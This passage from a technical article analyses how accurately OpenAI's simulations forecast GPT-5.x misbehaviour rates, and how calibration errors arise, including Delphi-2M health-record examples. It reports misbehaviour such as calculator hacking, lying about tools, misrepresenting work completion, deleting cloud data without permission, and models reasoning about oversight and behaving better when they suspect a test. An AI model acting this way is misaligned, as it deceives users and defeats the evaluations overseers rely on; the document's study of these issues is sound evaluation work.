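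That share was 0.66, so the test did not support the hypothesis, even though the simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories. The result also isn't strong evidence that the methods are equally good, because it depends largely on which method happened to score better in the three categories that supply most of the total.

The researchers attribute the result partly to the fact that many rates changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. When a rate stays the same, the previous-rate baseline is hard to beat, while the simulation is still biased. They therefore looked separately at the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer than the baseline in 8 of these and in 3 of the other 9. The geometric mean errors, calculated from the rounded rates, show the same pattern.

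| Change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Simulation | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold (11 categories) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Less than 1.5-fold (9 categories) | 1.5 | 1.2 |

OpenAI argues that large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. That is reasonable, and the previous-rate baseline can never predict one. But this comparison puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because the 11 categories are by definition the ones where it was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

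A developer would instead see which categories the simulation predicts will change. Going by the rounded rates, eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of the eight had the right direction, and four were closer to GPT-5.4's observed rate than GPT-5.2's rate was. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple, but it also predicted large falls in harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, all of which rose.

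### Correlation across categories and across changes

Williams and colleagues also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Including GPT-5.4, they had 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, 20 for each model. The log-scale correlation across all 60 was 0.91.

This shows that the simulation separates common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, but last year's rates do too. For GPT-5.4, last year's rates have a correlation of 0.87 with the observed rates, despite using no information about the new model. For example, fabricated facts remained common and extremism remained rare.

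A harder test is whether the simulation predicts how rates change. For each category, the analyst divides both the forecast and the observed rate by the previous rate, takes logarithms and correlates the results. For GPT-5.4 the correlation is 0.39, or 0.73 without calculator hacking. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because the previous rate appears in both ratios and a chance error in it moves both in the same direction. Still, the simulation seems to contain some information about what the new model changed, which the correlation of 0.91 cannot show.

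### Predicting the direction of change

The other baseline, Challenging Prompts, is a set of tests that OpenAI publishes in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models gave bad replies, so the percentage of bad replies is far higher than in ordinary use. However, a rise from one model to the next could predict a rise after release. The tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes over three releases.

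Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change by comparing the simulated rates of the old and new models. This comparison cancels any bias that affects both simulations equally.

| Observed change | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation was clearly useful for large changes but did little better than chance on small ones. With only 13 large changes, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 64% to almost 100%, even if the changes are treated as independent. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model compared passed every test. Williams and colleagues counted these ties as wrong, which is fair if the question is whether the tests gave a warning, but it widens the gap between the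 methods. In the ten cases where both made a prediction, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven.

The simulation's accuracy for large changes was 84% across all the tracked categories, including deception and other misaligned behaviour. The 92% figure for the 13 changes has been quoted more widely, often without its conditions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. In a post about the work, Williams and colleagues attribute the figure to the GPT-5.4 study, although nine of the 13 changes come from the two earlier releases.

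### Predicting rates from Challenging Prompts

A second hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than Challenging Prompts would. To turn test results into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line for each category, relating the logarithm of the observed rate to the logarithm of the share of bad replies in the tests. Each line was fitted to only three points, from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its test result.

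The simulation had the better likelihood score in six of nine categories, and the sign-flipping test gave a p-value of 0.047. Nine categories have only 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them were at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed result. Leaving out non-violent wrongdoing, one of the simulation's largest wins, would double the p-value to 0.094.

That win also depends on test results that later changed. In its March 2026 results, OpenAI gave pass rates for non-violent wrongdoing of 83.7% for GPT-5.1, 92.3% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for GPT-5.4. The fitted line extrapolated this steep improvement to a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) listed the two older models at 99.0% and 99.3%. OpenAI says generally that it retests the latest versions of its models and that results vary, but it gives no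 specific reason for this revision. With the later figures, the line would have extrapolated from a much smaller improvement.

Challenging Prompts was also a weak baseline. Its geometric mean error over the nine categories was about 3, compared with 1.5 for the simulation and 1.6 for the previous rates. Forecasting no change from the previous rates would therefore have beaten it by nearly as much as the simulation did. This is unsurprising because the tests were designed to find difficult cases, and OpenAI warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

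### How the results changed after registration

Williams and colleagues report both tests for the two registered versions of the GPT-5.4 forecasts and for the final version, which includes the corrections to the baselines.

| Version | Better than previous rates | p-value | Better than Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
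| 20 April, blind to outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Neither test was significant for the forecasts made before release. The lowest p-value, 0.006, came from blind forecasts but used a miscalculated Challenging Prompts baseline. The p-value of 0.047 used the correct baseline, but the researchers made that correction after they knew the outcomes. They write that this result should not be called confirmatory, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

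In the comparison with previous rates, the change between the last two versions comes from the miscopied rate for fabricated facts, a common category. Putting the wrong figure of 74 per 100,000 back into the likelihood formula turns the simulation's loss of about 100 points in that category into a win of about 121. This accounts for the whole difference in the average score and was enough to decide which method appeared better.

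OpenAI's shorter account describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered but does not mention that they were revised after release. The revision did not improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the day before the first registration, estimated that 99.9534% of replies were free of harassment, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000. The revised forecast was 36.5, further from the observed rate of 63.4.

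### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish simulated rates, but its next two system cards provide little new evidence of how accurate those rates are. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, included a forecast of 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies and a warning that the estimates sometimes had significant biases.

OpenAI did not check those forecasts against GPT-5.5's production rates. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains that the company had changed the simulation so much that the comparison would no longer be fair. OpenAI promises to prioritize such checks in future cards.

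The GPT-5.6 card gives a harassment forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in that release. This is less than a sixth of the figure in the GPT-5.5 card. Most of the gap probably comes from a change in procedure, because OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it simulated both models with the new procedure.

OpenAI now emphasizes this kind of comparison between two simulations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, bad responses about mental health would fall roughly 40%, concealed uncertainty would fall 10%, and misrepresented work completion would fall about 30%. It tested each change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories could appear to change by chance.

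The card also gives median multiplicative errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, based on comparing GPT-5.5's real replies with its simulated replies to the same conversations. These errors measure only how realistic the simulation is, whereas the error of a real forecast also depends on the change to a new model and on changes in what users ask.

OpenAI plots these errors against the number of events, with a funnel showing where about 90% of them would fall if chance were the only cause. For 10 real and 10 simulated events, the funnel extends to a factor of about 2.1. Most of the errors for disallowed content fall inside the funnel, but several for misaligned behaviour fall outside it, so more data alone would not remove them.

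The card comes closest to checking a forecast in its discussion of coding agents used inside OpenAI. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that monitoring of real internal use found increases "of similar magnitude", but the text gives no rates for either the simulation or real use.

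The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This relative result can be useful before release, but checking it requires both models' rates in real use, measured with the same grader on similar tasks.

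## Why predictions run too high or too low

A calibration check measures the size of a forecast's error but doesn't identify the cause. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. An error like this could come from an unrealistic simulation, old conversations that no longer resemble what users ask, or a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. Each cause needs a different remedy, so multiplying the next forecast by 21 might not correct it.

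To find the cause, an analyst changes one part of the forecast at a time and keeps the rest the same. Ruling out chance and grader error first is worthwhile because they can produce many of the same patterns.

### An unrealistic environment

A simulation can use the right model and the right conversations and still give the wrong rate, because the model's instructions, tools or sampling settings differ from those of the live product. Williams and colleagues measured this by running the GPT-5.4 simulation twice. In the forecast, GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations. After the release, they also had it reply to prefixes from its own conversations. This gave them three comparisons:

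- Environment error compares the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes with its real rate. The model and the type of conversation are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulation.
- Prefix error compares the two simulated rates. The model and the environment are the same, so the difference comes from the conversations.
- Full error compares the forecast with the real rate.

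The errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / simulated rate on own prefixes) × (simulated rate on own prefixes / real rate)

If one ratio is above 1 and the other below 1, they partly cancel. In these invented examples, the real rate is 40 per 100,000.

| Case | Forecast | Simulated rate on own prefixes | Prefix error | Environment error | Full error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the same direction | 10 | 20 | 2, too low | 2, too low | 4, too low |
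| Errors in opposite directions | 40 | 20 | 2, too high | 2, too low | 1 |
| The same, after fixing the environment | 80 | 40 | 2, too high | 1 | 2, too high |

The forecast in the middle row looks perfect because the errors in its two parts cancel. Making the environment realistic doubles both simulated rates and makes the forecast worse, so a developer who judged the repair by the full error alone might undo it.

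For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5. That remaining error is the prefix error. The full error for calculator hacking was 20.7, so its environment error must have been at least 20.7/2.5, or about 8. If GPT-5.4 had been simulated on its own conversations, it would have produced at most about 4 cases per 100,000, compared with 35.2 in real use. By the same reasoning, the environment error for extremism was 1.4 or more. Nothing can be inferred this way about most other categories, because their full errors were below 2.5.

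Another result suggests that the prefixes are not the main problem. When Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.1 reply to WildChat prefixes from 2023 and 2024, calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in the model's real use, even though the conversations were years out of date. This is only indirect evidence about GPT-5.4, which is a different model.

Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since corrected this difference. Calculator hacking depends on a working browser tool, so a simulated browser that behaved differently from the real one could easily have changed how often the hacking occurred.

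### Finding environment error before release

The full decomposition needs conversations with the new model, which don't exist until after release. Before then, a developer can measure environment error on the previous model by simulating that model on its own traffic. Williams and colleagues list simulated rates for each older model, presumably on its own conversations, in their results on the direction of change. The table compares these with the real rates for harassment and gives the forecast for the next model, all per 100,000 replies.

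| Older model | Simulated | Real | Next model | Forecast | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 32.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.2 | 70.4 | GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 | GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

All six simulated rates are too low, by factors of 1.2 to 2.1, so before GPT-5.4's release OpenAI could have suspected that the harassment forecast was also too low. The same reasoning would have failed for sexual content, where the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was slightly too high (100.3 against an observed 88.7) but the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low (92.1 against an observed 110.2).

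The GPT-5.5 system card cites this kind of comparison as evidence of bias in OpenAI's estimates, because GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates differed on the same traffic. The card also mentions two differences that more realistic tools would not fix. The simulation leaves out the live product's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected real rates of disallowed content to be lower than forecast. Removing personal details from conversations may also cause replies to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, presumably because a reply that refers to a deleted detail can look invented.

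Even occasional large errors make the other forecasts harder to use. As OpenAI points out, when a simulation with such errors predicts a large rise in some misbehaviour, the developer can't tell whether the rise is real or a simulation error.

### How realistic are simulated tools?

Environment error is hard to eliminate for tools because their output depends on files, websites and services that keep changing. When Williams and colleagues gave their simulator of coding tools extra information, the share of simulated sessions that another model judged real rose from 11.6% to 49.5%.

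Each kind of information helped on its own, and using them together helped more. The record of the original session let the simulator return the same result for the same tool call and reproduce temporary failures, such as a lost connection. The failures matter because models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. The record is less useful when the new model approaches the task differently from the old one. When a command needed nothing outside the code, the simulator could run it on a copy of the code from the time of the original session and return the actual output.

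The researchers improved the test and the simulator together over eight rounds, so that the simulator would not just learn to fool a weak judge. But a result near 50% can still hide a serious fault. Suppose the judge guesses at random in 99% of sessions and always spots the simulation in the other 1%. It would mistake the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, the same figure as in the test. If most of the misbehaviour occurred in that 1%, the simulated rate could be far from the real one.

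Comparing misbehaviour rates is therefore a better test than asking a judge. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own coding traffic were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. This is encouraging for coding agents at OpenAI, but when error bars are wide, two rates can differ by a large factor and still appear to match. The result also doesn't show that the calculator hacking error is gone, because that error occurred in ChatGPT, with a different set of tools.

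### Different inputs

Even in a perfect test environment, a model will misbehave at a different rate than in real use if the prompts are not representative. A test set of difficult requests is the most extreme case. In the Challenging Prompts tests, GPT-5.4 gave disallowed replies about harassment to 21.0% of the prompts, about 330 times the rate of 0.0634% of replies in real use. The ratio was about 60 for sexual content and about 1,200 for violence. Because the ratios differ so much, no single conversion factor would turn these test scores into event rates.

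WildChat is a milder case. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. About two thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from WildChat prefixes with forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic, using GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average multiplicative error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic. The models and graders were the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the conversations, although the two samples also weighted long and short conversations differently. WildChat was less useful for comparing models: its forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

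Errors varied widely between categories, which the average does not show. Sheahan and Carroll report that multiplicative errors were about 37 times larger in six categories they considered closely connected with agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, than in the others. The six were calculator hacking, lying about tools, fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, misrepresented work completion and claimed background work. A short chat from 2023 rarely includes tool output for a model to misstate or a long task for it to abandon, so it offers few opportunities for this kind of misbehaviour.

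The 37 does not mean that a typical forecast in these categories was wrong by a factor of 37. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so if the average error in the six categories were 37 times that of the rest, it would be at least 37, and the average over all eight misalignment categories in the post would be at least 28. Sheahan and Carroll report an average of 3.6. The two figures may come from different kinds of average. If the 37 comes from averaging the errors directly and the 3.6 from averaging their logarithms, a few very large errors could account for most of the 37.

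An analyst could test whether WildChat's lack of tool use explains the errors by dividing recent conversations into those with and without tools. If predictions from WildChat were accurate only for conversations without tools, the lack of tool use would be the likely cause. If they were poor for both groups, the age of the WildChat chats or the people who wrote them would be a more plausible cause.

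Delphi-2M's inputs changed in a similar way in Denmark, where the registries have no information on body mass index, smoking or alcohol. Shmatko and colleagues treated these as absent. Deleting the same information from British records and repeating the predictions would show how much of any error in Denmark the missing information could explain.

### Why the WildChat averages differ

Sheahan and Carroll's blog post and the paper by Williams and colleagues describe the same method but give different average errors for WildChat. They cover different models and categories.

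| Source | OpenAI models | Categories | Grader sees the reasoning | Grader does not see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 3 | All tracked | 2.44 | |
| Paper | 3 | Misalignment only | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Blog post | 5 | Misalignment only | 3.6 | 4.0 |

Limiting the paper's average to misalignment only raises it from 2.44 to 2.5. Most of the difference therefore comes from o3 and GPT-5, the two models that only the blog post includes. The post also attributes the difference to these added models. If all five models count equally and the categories match, o3 and GPT-5 must have had an average error of about 5 or 6.

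The paper's 2.44 is the right number to compare with the 1.75 for recent traffic, because both cover the same three models and all tracked categories. Comparing 3.6 with 1.75 would exaggerate the disadvantage of public data.

### Behaviour that changes under test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the predicted rate too low. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2's real conversations, in simulated replies to its own prefixes, and in traditional tests. The alignment tests give the model a chance to scheme or cheat. The capability tests are coding tasks and exam-style questions. The researchers used three measures:

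- A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each exchange and judged whether it came from a test or from real use.
- A monitor checked whether GPT-5.2's reasoning stated that someone was testing its alignment.
- Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others oversee the model.

| Share of exchanges | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
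| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | about 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The simulation is much closer to real use than any of the tests. Its rates are slightly lower on all three measures, so there is no sign that it made the model more suspicious than usual. Some real conversations look like tests because users try out the model's abilities or ask for help with schoolwork.

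The possible bias depends on how often the model suspects a test and how much it then changes its behaviour. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it reasons about oversight, and otherwise misbehaves at its usual rate. In a test with a metagaming rate of 61.9%, the measured rate of misbehaviour would be 38.1% of the usual one, too low by a factor of 2.6. In the simulation, where the metagaming rate was 0.076%, the effect would be negligible.

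This calculation assumes that metagaming is unrelated to the opportunity to misbehave. If nearly all the chances for some rare misbehaviour arise in conversations that look like tests, even a small amount of metagaming could matter. The calculation also counts only suspicions that appear in the written reasoning, so it would miss any cases where a model recognizes a test without mentioning it.

Monitors also rated how much metagaming affected the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real use, mostly because metagaming was much rarer in real use. Assuming exchanges without metagaming scored zero, those with it averaged about 82 in the scheming tests and 67 in real use. So when GPT-5.2 did reason about oversight in real use, that reasoning seems to have affected its decisions nearly as much as in the tests.

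A model may be able to identify a test without acting on it. The judge recognized almost every capability test, yet GPT-5.2's reasoning in those tests never mentioned an alignment test. The tests also contain different tasks from ordinary conversations, which could explain a difference in misbehaviour. To isolate the effect of suspicion, an analyst has to give the model the same task with and without the signs of a test. The judge relied largely on obvious signs that the analyst could remove, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

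These figures are for one model, and later models may be more suspicious. The news site Forkast reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol expresses metagaming more often than GPT-5.5 in evaluation and training tasks. More metagaming in such tasks wouldn't necessarily affect a simulation based on real conversations, but the comparison with real use needs repeating for each new model.

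### Records that leave out deaths

Delphi-2M learned its rates from records, so gaps in those records affect the rates it predicts. For example, the records contain no deaths before recruitment, because people had to be alive to join UK Biobank. Recruitment took place between 2006 and 2010, but participants' medical histories go back to birth, so this gap covers many years of each participant's life.

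Suppose the true death rate at age 50 is 3 per 1,000 person-years, and 60% of the records' time at that age comes from before recruitment. Deaths can appear in only the other 40%, so the rate that best fits the records is 1.2 per 1,000. Shmatko and colleagues show that the cohort's death rates are well below national estimates from the Office for National Statistics. The records also undercount diseases that often kill quickly. A person who developed an aggressive cancer at 45 and died at 46 could not have joined at 55, so the records lack both the diagnosis and the death.

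Validating on held-out participants can't reveal this error, because their records have the same gap. A model could match those records perfectly and still predict too few deaths for the general population. Comparing its predictions with national statistics reveals the error, although some of the difference will be real because UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and wealthier than average.

Recruitment also causes a less obvious error. Researchers recorded participants' weight, smoking and drinking when they joined, which is also when deaths could first appear in the data. A sequence model can therefore learn to predict a higher risk of death just because a weight measurement is present. To reduce this error, Shmatko and colleagues moved the dates of these entries by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They acknowledge that this probably also weakened the effects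 of weight, smoking and alcohol that the model learned.

One way to check for any remaining error is to insert a weight entry into a history and see how the predicted death rate changes. Delphi-2M has three body mass index categories. If all three raise the predicted rate by a similar amount, the model is responding to the presence of the entry rather than to the person's weight.

### Records that leave out diagnoses

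Gaps in UK Biobank's hospital data also affect predictions for diseases other than septicaemia. Shmatko and colleagues found that, for diseases that usually only hospitals record, Delphi-2M predicts rates ten times higher on average for people who already have another hospital record.

Missing records alone can make predictions run too high or too low. For example, suppose everyone has the same septicaemia rate of 2 per 1,000 per year. Of 1,000 people, 500 have hospital records available, and 300 of those already have a hospital diagnosis.

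| What the model sees | People | Hospital records available | Recorded rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital diagnosis | 300 | 300 | 2.0 |
| No hospital diagnosis | 700 | 200 | 0.57 |

A model that fits these records will predict 3.5 times as much septicaemia in people with a hospital diagnosis as in people without one, although the two groups are equally healthy. In a country with complete hospital records, its predictions for people without a diagnosis would be too low by a factor of 3.5.

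To separate the effect of missing hospital records from that of poorer health, an analyst could retrain the model using only people and periods with complete records. Any difference that disappeared would have come from the missing data. This requires knowing which records are complete, but a person with no hospital diagnoses may have missing records or may never have been to hospital.

### Errors that appear only within groups

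A model can be well calibrated for a whole population and badly calibrated within every part of it. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, give an example using tables of health data instead of sequences. They trained generative models to imitate a simulated population of 50,000 Australian adults. They then fitted a standard risk model to each synthetic copy and tested that model's predictions of heart disease and stroke on the original population.

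For one type of generative model, the calibration slope differed from the ideal of 1 by only 0.048 across the whole population, but by 0.15 to 0.35 within each of five groups defined by neighbourhood disadvantage. Small group sizes are unlikely to explain this, because the slope of a risk model fitted to the original data was off by no more than 0.08 in any group. Kuo and colleagues report only the size of each deviation, so we can't tell whether slopes that were too steep in some groups offset slopes that were too shallow in others.

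Delphi-2M reproduces the broad pattern of more disease in poorer areas, but this doesn't show that its predicted rates are right within each area or ethnic group. A separate calibration plot for each would test that.

### Poor fit for rare events

Sequence models have few examples of rare events to learn from. Measuring the resulting error is difficult because nobody knows the true probability of a rare sentence or medical history. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by training language models on text generated by another model. They could then calculate each sentence's exact probability under the original model and compare it with the new models' estimates.

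The new models gave too little probability to sentences from the original, and the shortfall was greater for rarer sentences. More training data reduced this error but did not eliminate it. The models tended to give too much probability to ill-formed sentences.

Small errors in token probabilities can compound over a long reply. If a model gives each of 50 tokens 2% too little probability, it gives the whole reply only 36% of the correct probability (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). But an event's rate is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that contain it, and probability missing from some replies must go to others. The predicted rate could therefore be too high even if the model underestimates the probability of many individual replies, especially if the event consists of strange or garbled text.

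The models in that study were far smaller than current ones, so the sizes of their errors are mainly of historical interest, but the design could still be applied to Delphi-2M. Shmatko and colleagues trained a second version of their model on 400,000 histories generated by the first. Its average AUC on real data was 0.74, three percentage points below the original's. AUC measures ranking, but they could study calibration by comparing the two models' predicted rates for the same histories. Delphi-2M's own rates are the true rates for the histories it generated, so if the second version tended to predict lower rates for rare diseases, that error would have come from training.

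If predictions are increasingly too low for rarer events, the calibration plot has a slope below 1. Sampling noise in the forecasts can also lower the slope, for the reasons given in the previous sections. Simulating more replies or futures distinguishes the two causes, because it reduces the noise but not the model's errors.

### Drift over time

Event rates change over time, so a forecast that was accurate when it was made can be wrong by the time anyone checks it. If diagnoses of a disease rise by 3% a year and a model's training data are ten years old on average, the observed rate will be about 1.34 times the predicted rate. Forecasts for chatbot traffic also become inaccurate when a new product, a world event or the start of a school term changes what people ask.

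The GPT-5.2 conversations in Williams and colleagues' data date from 11 December to 31 January, while the GPT-5.4 outcomes come from 12 to 26 March. The prefixes were about six to fifteen weeks old when the outcomes were collected, and they included the Christmas holidays. The researchers chose a long period to cover a wider range of conversations. They later concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better, because misbehaviour rates varied so much within each deployment.

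Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. The GPT-5.5 system card adds that OpenAI's processing and evaluation systems change over time. A developer can separate these effects by using the same model, instructions and grader to simulate and grade replies to prefixes from successive weeks. Any trend beyond chance then comes from the conversations.

Shmatko and colleagues found no substantial shift in diagnostic patterns during UK Biobank's follow-up. This makes drift a less likely explanation for errors within the cohort, but it doesn't rule out changes in individual diseases or in later years.

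Long forecasts can also go wrong without any change in the population. Delphi-2M's rates become outdated as a person ages, and small errors accumulate when the model generates a history one event at a time. Limited data on people over 80 add to the problem, and Shmatko and colleagues say the model doesn't reliably cover those ages. An analyst can distinguish these errors from drift by predicting the same year from different starting points, such as 2010 and 2018. The population and recording practices in the target year are the same for both forecasts, so a larger error in the 2010 forecast is due to its length or to changes since 2010. Comparing two-year forecasts made in different years isolates the effect of those changes.

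### Training data with too many events

Developers sometimes train a model on a sample in which a rare event is more common than in reality, because a balanced sample makes training faster. If they keep everyone with a disease but only one in 100 of the people without it, the odds of disease in the sample are 100 times the real odds, and a model that fits the sample correctly will predict the inflated odds.

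| True risk | Predicted risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1% | 91 |
| 1 in 10 | 91.7% | 9.2 |

For rare events, the predictions are off by a nearly constant factor, so the points on a logarithmic plot lie along a line parallel to the diagonal. They bend towards the diagonal at the top because a probability can't exceed 1. The error doesn't change the model's AUC, so a developer who checks only discrimination won't notice it.

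The electrocardiogram model from an earlier section has a similar pattern, with a slope of 1.06 but actual odds only about 13% of the predicted odds. Resampling could explain this, but so could testing the model in a population with much less heart disease than the one its training data came from. The developers can tell which by comparing the share of cases in the training sample with the share in the population it came from.

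### From pattern to cause

A pattern on a calibration plot usually has more than one possible cause, and several may be present at once. The table lists the most likely causes and a test that helps tell them apart.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| All rates too high or too low by a similar factor | Training sample with too many events; population with different overall risk; mistake in the units | Compare the share of events in the training sample, its source population and the test population |
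| Slope below 1, with the rarest rates too low | Sampling noise in the forecasts; poor fit for rare events | Enlarge the simulation and see whether the slope moves towards 1 |
| One category far from the diagonal | Unrealistic tool or environment; inputs that lack the opportunity for the event | Simulate a released model on its own recent traffic |
| One subgroup wrong | Missing records; errors that cancel across groups | Repeat the check using only people with complete records |
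| Error grows with the length of the forecast | Outdated rates; accumulated errors in generated sequences; drift | Predict the same year from several starting dates, then compare short forecasts made in different years |

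## Correcting miscalibrated rates

A correction adjusts a model's predicted rates without retraining the model. The analyst fits it to cases with known outcomes, then applies it to later predictions. Corrections with more parameters can remove more kinds of error, but they need more events. With too few events, they fit chance variation and carry it into later predictions.

### One factor for every rate

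The simplest correction multiplies every prediction by the observed-to-expected ratio:

corrected rate = predicted rate × (total observed events / total expected events)

The factor is 1.18 for the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts. The analyst needs only the totals to calculate it, and about 115 events are enough to estimate it to within 20%.

Multiplying every forecast by the same factor works if all the rates are off by the same proportion, but GPT-5.4's were not. A factor of 1.18 would raise the calculator hacking forecast from 1.7 to only 2.0, but the observed rate was 35.2. It would also raise the forecast for concealed uncertainty from 339 to 400, further from the observed 246.8. The geometric mean of the category ratios gives a larger factor, 1.48, which corrects the forecast for a typical category but makes the total too high.

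### A slope and an intercept

If the error grows or shrinks steadily across the range, the analyst can use the fitted calibration line as the correction:

corrected rate = λ₀ × exp(a) × (λ/λ₀)ᵇ

Here λ is the predicted rate, λ₀ the reference rate, a the intercept and b the slope. Suppose λ₀ is 1 in 1,000, exp(a) is 1.5 and b is 0.8. A prediction of 1 in 100,000 becomes 3.8 in 100,000, while a prediction of 1 in 100 falls only slightly, to 0.95 in 100.

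Fitting the slope requires events at both ends of the range. If the slope's standard error is 0.05, that uncertainty alone makes the corrected rate uncertain by a factor of 1.6 at two orders of magnitude from the reference rate, and by a factor of 2.5 at four.

A slope that comes from sampling noise applies only to simulations of the same size. In the earlier example, errors of half an order of magnitude produced a slope of 0.8. A simulation four times as large would roughly halve those errors and raise the slope to 0.94. The old slope would then overcorrect the lowest forecasts. It would multiply a forecast two orders of magnitude below the reference rate by 2.5, when 1.3 would be enough.

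### A factor for each category

Separate correction factors for each category can correct errors that differ between categories, but small counts make these factors unreliable. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 events in a category and 2 occur. The raw factor is 4, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.5 to 14. If the true factor were 1.2, two or more events would still occur in about one such category in eight.

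Shrinkage pulls uncertain factors towards the common one. Assume that the true factors vary between categories according to a gamma distribution with mean m and standard deviation m/√k. The best estimate for a category with O observed and E expected events is then

factor = (O + k) / (E + k/m)

This is the ratio the analyst would get by adding k imaginary events to the observed count and k/m to the expected count. The table uses a common factor of 1.2.

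| Observed | Expected | Raw factor | k = 16 (factors similar) | k = 4 | k = 1 (factors very different) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.30 | 1.57 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 50 | 4 | 3.41 | 3.83 | 3.95 |

With k = 4, the category with two events gets a factor of 1.57. The category with 200 events has the same raw factor but keeps almost all of it. Shrinkage also avoids a factor of zero, which would set the predicted rate to zero for any event that happened not to occur in the observed data.

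A negative binomial regression with the logarithm of the expected count as an offset estimates both m and k. The exponential of the intercept gives m, and 1/α gives k. The regression needs many categories. Delphi-2M's 1,256 diseases should be enough, but with OpenAI's 20 categories, a single extreme error like calculator hacking could greatly reduce the estimate of k and weaken the shrinkage for the other categories.

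Applying the factor to Delphi-2M is simple because its logits are the logarithms of rates. Adding 0.45 to a disease's logit multiplies its rate by 1.57.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

Developers of classifiers usually adjust log-odds instead of rates. For a predicted probability p, the log-odds are z = log(p/(1 − p)). Temperature scaling divides them by a number T, and Platt scaling multiplies them by a slope A and adds an intercept B:

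temperature: corrected p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

Platt: corrected p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Az + B)))

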